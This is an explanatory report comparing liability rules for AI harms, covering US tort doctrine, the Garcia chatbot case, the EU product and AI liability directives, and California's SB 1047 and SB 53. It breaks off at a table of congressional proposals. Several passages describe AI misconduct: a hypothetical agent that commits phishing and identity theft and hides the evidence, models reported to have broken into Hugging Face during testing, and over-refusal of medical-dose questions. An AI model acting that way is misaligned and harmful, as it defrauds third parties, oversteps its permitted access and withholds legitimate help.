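# Liability law as a tool of AI governance: the rival proposals and their critics

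## What liability rules are on offer, and how would each treat the same AI accident?

Liability law decides who pays when one party harms another. For accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), the most important branch is tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever harmed them, even without a contract between them. In the United States, judges in each state have built most of tort law case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute. Tort law compensates victims, but it comes up in debates about governing AI because it also deters: a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The alternative is advance regulation, which binds a developer before any harm occurs, for example through testing or licensing duties. A legislature or an agency has to write those rules first, whereas tort law already applies to AI companies. For that reason,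 *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes tort law as a possible stopgap.

Lawyers disagree about which tort rule should apply to AI accidents: negligence, product liability or strict liability. The rules differ in what a victim has to prove. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Less of it concerns deployers, the businesses and people who use those models. A legal system can use more than one rule, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose different approaches for different AI harms.

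### What a claimant must prove

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage but narrow for purely financial loss and emotional distress. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may therefore have no claim. Courts consider precedent, expert opinion and industry custom when deciding whether a defendant breached the duty, and a company that ignored common safety practice is in a weak position. To prove causation, the claimant must connect the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct, for example by showing that the extra testing the developer skipped would have prevented the accident.

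Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defect in its product, in principle without proof of carelessness. American courts developed it in the middle of the twentieth century, partly because injured consumers could seldom find out what had gone wrong inside a factory. US law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one specimen, such as a single cracked bottle in a sound batch.
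- A design defect is a flaw in the whole product line.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction or warning.

Liability for manufacturing defects is still strict. A court can compare a cracked bottle with the maker's own design, and it does not matter how careful the factory was. This comparison cannot reveal a design defect, because every unit matches the design. Courts therefore tend to compare the design with a safer one that the maker could have chosen, and ask whether the added safety was worth the cost (the risk-utility test). That is very nearly the question in a negligence case, so Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes "strict" product liability as having drifted towards negligence for design and warning defects.

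Design-defect law has drifted away from strict liability unevenly. Under a standard California jury instruction, once the claimant shows that a design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Some courts also use a consumer-expectations test, which treats a product as defective if it is less safe than consumers may legitimately expect. Ramakrishnan considers that test arguably the only truly strict form of design liability.

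Strict liability proper requires neither carelessness nor a defect. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that stay highly risky even when done carefully. Blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger are the standard examples. The claimant need only show that the activity caused the harm and that the harm came from what makes the activity dangerous. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does.

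### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability can apply only if AI software is a product, and American courts have not settled that. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot sued the company that ran it, and in 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined to dismiss the suit. She held that a chatbot built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) is a product for product liability purposes, so far as the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in it.

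The ruling is a weak precedent because it came before any trial and does not bind other courts. A settlement was reported in January 2026, so no appeal court would review the ruling. Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeal court has treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as one, while a California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products but let the negligence claims against them proceed.

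Even a favourable answer would leave gaps, because product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan lists several dangers that fall outside it, including two that negligence law covers: the theft of a model from a developer with poor security, and an injury to an outsider from a model that the developer uses only in-house.

### One accident under three rules

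Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that runs industrial machinery, and an accident would destroy $1 billion of other people's property. Without precautions, the chance of the accident is 5%, so the expected loss is $50 million. Safeguard A costs $20 million and cuts the chance to 2%. Adding safeguard B costs another $15 million and cuts the chance to 1%.

On the usual economic reading, reasonable care means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to avert. It therefore requires safeguard A, which averts $30 million of expected loss for $20 million, but not safeguard B, which averts $10 million for $15 million. A developer that installs only A has met its duty. A 2% chance of the accident remains, which amounts to an expected loss of $20 million, and under negligence the victims bear that loss.

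Under strict liability the developer would pay for every accident, but it would buy the same safeguards, because A still saves more than it costs and B does not. The remaining $20 million would now fall on the developer, which can decide whether it releases the agent. Suppose the release would earn $12 million after the developer has paid for A. The developer would release the agent under negligence and keep the $12 million, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $8 million and would not release it.

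Holding back is the better result if users and third parties would gain less than $8 million from the release beyond what they pay for it, a figure the developer's accounts don't show. If nobody except the developer gains, society is $8 million better off without the release. If the unpaid gains exceed $8 million, strict liability has stopped a release worth having.

Product liability would probably produce the same result as negligence. The victims would have to argue that the agent was defective because it lacked safeguard B, and a court using the risk-utility test would find that the safer design cost $15 million to prevent $10 million of harm. The developer should be able to show this even in California, where it bears the burden of proof. And if B consists of employees who watch for signs of trouble, it is hardly part of the agent's design.

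Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a complication. Developers tend to code safeguards as goals, such as "do not crash". Any harm that a safeguard was coded to prevent may then count as a malfunction under the Third Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, however careful the design was. On that reading, the victims could ignore safeguard B and sue over the failure of safeguard A, and the developer would have to pay the $20 million after all. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He proposes returning to an older test based on consumer expectations, since consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to be free of all risk.

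### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability in several papers and essays. He starts from the fact that courts in negligence cases examine precautions but mostly don't question the underlying activity, which is why the developer in the example can go ahead. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether such a large vehicle was necessary.

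Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases. They would check whether the developer had run the standard tests and installed the standard guardrails, but not whether anyone should have released so poorly understood a system at all. Yet AI safety is an unsolved research problem, and a developer can follow every known best practice and still leave a large risk. Weil would therefore have courts apply strict liability to the creation of frontier systems, as they do to blasting.

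The other argument is that negligence can be hard to prove. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent turns to phishing and identity theft and hides the evidence. The user was not careless. To recover damages from the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it failed to take and that would have prevented the fraud, and they may not be able to. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. It would make the developer liable for an agent's conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

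In the worked example, a claim can fail on causation alone. Civil claimants generally have to show that their account is more likely than not. Safeguard A meets that standard because it would prevent three in five of the accidents that happen without it. Safeguard B would prevent only one in two of those that remain, which is just short of more likely than not. If those statistics were the only evidence, the victims could persuade a court that the developer should have installed B and still recover nothing.

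In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, offered state legislatures a text that would avoid these problems for the largest disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Strict liability would apply once a model had caused any one of the following:

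- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries could come from one event or accumulate over twelve months across a single developer's models. The example accident, at exactly $1 billion, would fall just short of the threshold.

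Anyone who suffered such harm could sue, alone or in a class action, and so could the state's attorney general. The defendants would be companies that have carried out very large training runs (the draft's suggested threshold is 10²⁶ operations). If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full sum from any of them. Deployers, resellers, cloud hosts and ordinary users would not be liable under the act, though other law would still apply to them.

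The drafters complain that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses with little ability to test the models. The bill would void any clause that obliges such a business to cover a frontier developer's liability under the act, and it would override forced arbitration and liability waivers. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But the bill's thresholds are high, so it would not help Weil's phishing victims or a family suing over a single death, as in *Garcia*.

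### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, offers a qualified defence of negligence. His central argument is that general-purpose models produce benefits their developers cannot charge for, so strict liability makes a developer bear all the costs of its activity while it collects only part of the gains.

The harm from this would come more from many small decisions than from cancelled releases. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with just as strong a reason to refuse that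 particular question, and that no legislature is likely to enact a subsidy precise enough to change the model's answer.

Ramakrishnan also rejects the lesson that Weil draws from the SUV. Courts do find that it was unreasonable to carry on a dangerous activity at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts took that approach to AI, a jury in the worked example could decide that it was careless to impose an expected loss of $20 million on strangers for a profit of $12 million. Negligence liability would then keep the agent off the market too, unless the wider benefits made up the difference.

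The drug case may not be very reassuring. A drug that nobody should take is an extreme case, and a frontier model useful to millions of people is not much like it. Ramakrishnan has shown that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a product. We can still only guess whether judges and juries would use it that way against a popular product, and Weil's pessimism on that point is at least as plausible as optimism.

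Negligence and strict liability differ less in what a claimant must prove than they seem to. Ramakrishnan observes that courts have often relaxed the rules on causation when they would have shut out a whole class of deserving claimants, as happened with asbestos. To prove carelessness, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability. If a model encourages a user to commit suicide, or does something that would be a crime in a human, that alone should be enough to put the case before a jury. This would bring negligence close to strict liability for flagrant failures. The rules remain far apart when a model makes a reasonable-looking mistake, such as a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. A careful developer would owe nothing for that under negligence but full damages under a general rule of strict liability.

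If strict liability applied only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, it would not cover the medical chatbot. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help might, but the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code is a less clear case, because defenders need it as much as attackers do. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives better incentives when the damage would exceed everything the developer owns, but does not claim that any liability rule can replace advance regulation.

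Some critics of strict liability take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many such people post, critics argued that the comparison with dynamite and wild animals fails because everyone agrees that those are dangerous and they have already caused accidents, whereas experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. The critics would prefer demanding, clearly defined duties, with the developer having to prove that it met them. They also thought legislatures were much more likely to accept such a rule. Reversing the burden of proof would help victims who cannot see inside an AI company, but it would not make the developer in the example liable for the $20 million, because that developer could prove that it had been careful.

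### Would a US court apply strict liability today?

On most accounts, courts would probably not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to do so, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, but courts seldom add to the list of them, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and typically decline to apply the doctrine to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands. The Third Restatement also excludes any activity in common usage, and Ramakrishnan expects that exclusion to matter more as dangerous capabilities spread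 to more developers.

Weil disagrees about common usage, since very few organisations have the computing power to train a frontier model. But in the forum debate he quoted an earlier paper in which he had conceded that mechanically applying existing doctrine would probably not produce strict liability, and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation. He argues that courts *should* take that step if the evidence of risk persuades them.

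Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks it is a short step to classing advanced AI as ultrahazardous and applying strict liability. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, wrote days after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services during testing. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that guardrails remain imperfect. That leaves a risk that care cannot remove, which is much of what the legal definition of ultrahazardous requires. Under strict liability, juries would also not have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care means.

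Porcaro acknowledges the argument's weak point. Courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and the known losses in these break-ins were of data. The other rules also fit the incident badly. Product liability might not apply because OpenAI was testing the models rather than selling them, and negligence law offers limited protection against purely financial loss. Porcaro expects somebody to try the strict-liability argument in court soon, and suggests that state legislatures could adopt the rule without waiting for the outcome.

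## Why did the European Union adopt one AI liability law and drop another?

The European Union (EU) set out to settle by statute several questions that American courts are still deciding case by case. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two liability laws. One would extend the EU's 1985 product liability rules to software. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would help people sue over AI under national fault-based law, roughly the European counterpart of negligence. Each needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The two bodies adopted the product law in October 2024. The AI Liability Directive never reached a vote of the full Parliament, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

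The Commission designed the two laws as a package. Under the product law, individuals could claim from manufacturers without proving fault, but only for certain kinds of damage. The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims against anyone whose fault had caused damage through an AI system, including deployers. Both companies and individuals could have claimed under it for any loss that national law compensates. Both laws were directives, so each of the 27 member states would have to write them into its own law, a step known as transposition.

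### The law that passed

The revised Product Liability Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, whether it sits on the buyer's device or runs in the cloud. This settles for Europe the question that *Garcia* raised in Florida. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not count information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book. It is less clear whether a court would treat a chatbot's dangerous answer to a medical question as information or as part of a product.

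A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the consumer-expectations test that some US courts use. Judges must consider foreseeable use (which includes some misuse), cybersecurity requirements and any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings help the manufacturer less than they would under Geistfeld's proposal for the US, because listing side effects cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But the release of a better version does not by itself show that the old one was defective.

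Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect lies in software or updates that they still control. A company that fails to supply a necessary security update may also be liable, although the directive does not require anyone to issue updates. If an update, or the system's own continued learning, changes the product substantially, the directive treats the result as a new product.

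An injured person can sue both the manufacturer of the finished product and the maker of a defective component. Someone injured by a robot could claim from the robot company and, if the AI model inside was defective, from the model's developer. Either would owe the full sum. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable instead. Shops and some online marketplaces become liable if they cannot name a responsible company within a month. Contracts cannot exclude this liability, and national laws cannot cap it. These rules do not make a business liable merely for using an AI system.

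Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. To help them, the European Parliament and Council provided for court-ordered disclosure. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the company must hand over the relevant evidence, and the court can require it to present that evidence in an understandable form. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

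- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules that aim to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause such damage. A broader presumption, which may matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, for instance because the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The company can rebut any of these presumptions and still win.

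A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence could matter for AI because a developer might argue that no existing test would have revealed the fault. The victim could reply that everyone knows such systems behave unpredictably, and that the directive holds manufacturers responsible for unexpected behaviour. The directive does not make clear which argument should succeed. Member states may remove the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national plans, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for everything except genetic engineering products.

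The directive compensates only people, not companies, for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, or data used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. Weil's phishing victims would recover nothing under the directive, and neither would the owners of the $1 billion of property in the earlier worked example if that property were factory equipment. Both groups could still try to claim under other national laws.

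Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. They lose the exemption if they charge for it or, in most cases, if they take users' personal data in exchange. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their rights expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years.

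### A slow start in the member states

The new rules apply to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December" but was corrected.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until the same day to transpose the directive, but only about a third had published draft laws by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

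Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, and the German, Slovak and Dutch ones were on course for adoption in the autumn. Another seven, including France, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a company and have to rely on existing national rules until the new law is in force.

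National laws may also differ more than the directive allows. It forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, except on listed points. Yet Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases, and courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

### The law that failed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to make it easier for victims to prove, as fault-based law requires, that somebody's carelessness led an opaque system to produce a particular output. The proposal left the meaning of fault and damage to national law and changed only the rules of proof.

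Courts would have gained the power to order disclosure about "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined in the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation. A victim could have asked for an order before suing if the company had already refused a request. If a defendant had ignored the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. Suppose a delivery company flies an AI-controlled drone outside the area its instructions allow, and the drone injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to prove that the company broke a rule meant to prevent such injuries, and that the drone's action caused the injury. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the drone's action, the court would presume that it did. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that its breach could not have caused the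 accident. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would apply only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions over strict liability, as the least intrusive option. The Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Consumer groups and academics supported the idea in the Commission's consultation, but most businesses thought it disproportionate. The Commission planned to review the case for strict liability and compulsory insurance after five years.

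### How it fell

Legislators set the proposal aside until they had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated version in July 2024. In September the Parliament's research service published a study that called for a much broader law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, the study recommended covering general-purpose AI and ordinary software, and discussed a mixture of strict and fault-based liability. It also favoured a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to a summary on LexBlog, the study also recommended covering discrimination and purely financial loss.

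Many governments wanted a weaker law or none. The Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024) collects the views that fourteen of them gave in October 2024. France recalled that most member states had voiced serious reservations in May about continuing the talks, and asked that the talks not resume. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit, and Sweden wanted the presumption removed.

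Several governments doubted that the proposal would help victims much. Belgium objected that it was too complicated for what it offered, since the presumption covered only one part of the causal chain. The Netherlands gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. Before the family could use the presumption, it would have to prove that the accident happened because the AI failed to recognise the chair, and not because the steering failed. But Croatia accepted the presumption because it resembled Croatian law on dangerous objects and activities, and Italy was willing to keep it on conditions.

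Opposition had grown by November 2024. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, reported that at a meeting on 11 November many governments saw no added value in the proposal, and that France, Italy and Denmark were the most eager to drop it. On 11 February 2025, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) listed it among the planned withdrawals. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason, but said it would consider another proposal or a different approach.

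In May the Parliament's internal market committee, which had an advisory role, called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the lead committee to propose rejecting it. The European Commission approved the withdrawal in July and made it official on 6 October 2025 with a notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The notice withdrew 32 proposals in all, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025).

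### American pressure or an older deadlock?

The February announcement coincided with the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's approach to regulating AI. The timing suggests that the Commission may have given way to US pressure. Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) accepts that US opposition may have played a part, but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

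The governments' comments support this, since they predate the summit by months. The work programme's annexes also run to 29 pages and cover many unrelated proposals, so officials can hardly have written them in response to one speech.

Deadlock does not fully explain why the Commission dropped the proposal when it did. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing, and Axel Voss, the German member steering the proposal through Parliament, planned to publish a draft report in June. The Commission was clearing out stalled legislation, and most probably decided not to wait because governments' resistance had left the proposal with little chance of passing. American complaints may have made that decision easier, but there is little evidence of this beyond the timing.

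### Two victims after the withdrawal

Suppose a household robot with a faulty AI system knocks its owner over and breaks the owner's hip. Under the new product rules, the owner can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness, obtain evidence through the court and benefit from the presumptions, so the withdrawal of the second directive makes little difference. It would matter more if the robot had no defect and a careless business had been operating it. The victim would then have to prove fault and causation under national law, without the help the directive would have given.

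If an employer's AI system rejects a qualified job applicant because of bias in its training data, the product directive gives the applicant no claim. It does not impose liability for discrimination, or for lost earnings without an injury. The applicant can still rely on national tort law and anti-discrimination law. EU equality law already eases the burden of proof in some cases, as Czechia pointed out to the Council of the European Union. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation and a right to complain to a regulator, but no right to compensation.

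The AI Liability Directive would have given this applicant a way to obtain evidence. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the proposal used AI recruitment services as an example. A court could have ordered the employer or the system's supplier to disclose records about how the system worked. If the records showed that the training data fell short of the AI Act's quality standards, and that this had probably affected the system's output, the court would have presumed that the shortfall caused that output. The applicant would still have had to prove that the output was why they did not get the job.

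The proposed directive would not have helped many rejected job applicants, because the European Commission excluded damage from human decisions in which the AI system had only supplied information or advice. If a recruiter had read the system's ranking before rejecting an applicant, the employer could have argued that the directive did not apply. Belgium, quoting the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, warned that this invited companies to have employees rubber-stamp the system's output. Frattone suggests in Verfassungsblog that, had the directive been adopted, courts could have closed the loophole by treating any decision the AI system had substantially shaped as the system's own.

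### Regret and relief

SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025* quotes Voss's angry response to the withdrawal. He accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach to AI liability" that benefits only Big Tech and leaves European start-ups facing 27 national systems. Civil society groups protested in an open letter. Frattone expects victims to lose more than businesses. Companies would have needed national lawyers even under the proposal, because it did not change the substance of national liability law. Victims who cannot get evidence may not sue, or may accept private settlements that hide who was responsible.

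Insurers had wanted the proposed AI Liability Directive withdrawn unless it added something to the AI Act and the product liability directive. Insurance Europe's *Updated key messages on AILD* argued that national tort law usually deals with the losses that the product liability directive leaves out, and that nobody had shown these losses would be central to AI claims. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back* welcomed the prospect of less digital regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

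Voss and Virkkunen used the same argument for opposite conclusions. The proposal would not have ended the patchwork of national rules, because it left fault, damages and the standard of proof to national law and let countries favour claimants further. But it would have set a minimum standard for access to evidence, and the claim that existing law suffices is weakest on that point. France told the Council of the European Union that its courts can already order a company to produce evidence before a trial. Austrian courts generally cannot collect evidence at that stage, so a job applicant rejected by an algorithm has lost more through the withdrawal in Austria than in France.

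## What did California's SB 1047 propose, and what has Congress considered since?

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt with what the developers of the largest AI models should do to prevent accidents, whereas the two EU directives dealt mainly with what a victim must prove after one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Members of Congress have since made at least four liability proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

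### Which models and harms SB 1047 covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. It would also have covered new versions of those models if the additional training, or fine-tuning, took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would then have counted as the developer. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar figures would have risen only with inflation, so small companies would have stayed outside the law even as computing became cheaper.

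Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
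- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### A duty of care, not a guarantee

To hold a developer liable under SB 1047, the state would have had to prove that the developer had violated one of the bill's duties, and the central duty was to take reasonable care. People often wrongly describe the bill as making developers liable for any catastrophe their models caused.

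Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install suitable safeguards. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. Much of the bill would have regulated developers before any harm occurred, and its central requirement, to take reasonable care, was a negligence standard.

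A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer managed risk. None would have been conclusive, so a developer could have matched the rest of the industry and still lost.

One provision of SB 1047 went further than negligence law usually does by prohibiting developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A court would have had to examine the decision to release the model, which Weil expects judges not to do in ordinary negligence cases. A catastrophe would still not by itself have proved that the risk was unreasonable.

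The industrial accident in the earlier worked example caused $1 billion of damage, twice the bill's threshold, but it would have been a critical harm only if the agent's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it, or if the court found the accident comparably grave. A developer that had installed safeguard A and followed the bill's procedures would have had a good defence, because safeguard B cost more than it was expected to save. The victims would still have borne the remaining $20 million of expected loss.

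Weil (2024) criticized this gap in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*. He welcomed the bill's precautions but doubted that they would be enough. If a model caused a disaster that no known precaution would have prevented, the attorney general would have found it extremely hard to prove that the developer's safety plan had been inadequate. Weil wanted developers to pay damages in such cases too, so that they would look for precautions beyond those a court might demand.

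He was writing in May 2024 about an earlier draft that required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Legislators later changed this to "reasonable care", probably a lower standard, so his complaint applies more strongly to the final bill.

### Who could sue, and for how much

Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could have sued a developer over unsafe practices, although employees who suffered retaliation for reporting dangers could have asked a court to intervene. The bill gave victims no private right of action, but they could still have sued under ordinary tort law, and their lawyers would probably have cited a violation of the statute as evidence of negligence. Developers could not have used contracts to pass their liability to customers. If a group of companies had structured itself to avoid liability, a court could have made the affiliates pay.

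The attorney general could have sought damages, punitive damages, a court order and a civil penalty. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. Weil objected that training cost is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an article defending the bill, describes a late amendment as preventing the attorney general from suing until critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, had asked for the change. Under the earlier draft, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

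The final wording was narrower than that description. Only the civil penalty required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be large enough to count as critical harm. Court orders had no such condition, so the attorney general could apparently have asked a judge to enforce the testing or audit duties before anything went wrong. The June version required harm or an imminent risk for court orders and damages but not for the penalty, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

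The amendment still weakened the bill. A developer that skipped its safety tests would have risked a court order, but as with tort law, it would have faced a financial penalty only if its carelessness caused harm or came close to causing it.

### The opponents and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

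Brookings documents that some of the opponents' claims were mistaken. Researchers at Caltech objected that nobody could guarantee a model would never cause catastrophic harm, but the draft at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The draft did require some statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly lying, and legislators removed the provision anyway. Opponents also warned that the bill would burden start-ups and academics, but very few of them could spend $100 million on training a model.

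The objections about open models, which anyone can download and modify, were more serious. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that developers could not meet the shutdown requirement for such models because they lose control of them on release. The June text was ambiguous about this, and the final text required a shutdown capability only for models that the developer controlled. But a jury might still have found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, since users can remove the safeguards. According to Brookings, removing them takes less than $2.50 and 45 minutes of work.

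Brookings replies that existing tort law may already require the same care as the bill. If so, the bill would have created little new liability for open models, but that also weakens the claim that it would have made the public much safer. It would mainly have spelled out the duty in advance and given a public official the power to enforce it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections concern which models the bill covered, so they would apply equally to a strict-liability law with the same thresholds, and a legislature could answer them by covering more developers.

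California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care but kept duties of disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and respect whistleblower protections. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that honestly published a weak safety plan and followed it could comply with SB 53 but might well have violated SB 1047.

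### Four proposals in Congress

The federal proposals range from immunity for developers to liability without carelessness.

| Proposal | Standard of liability | Who may sue | Harms covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
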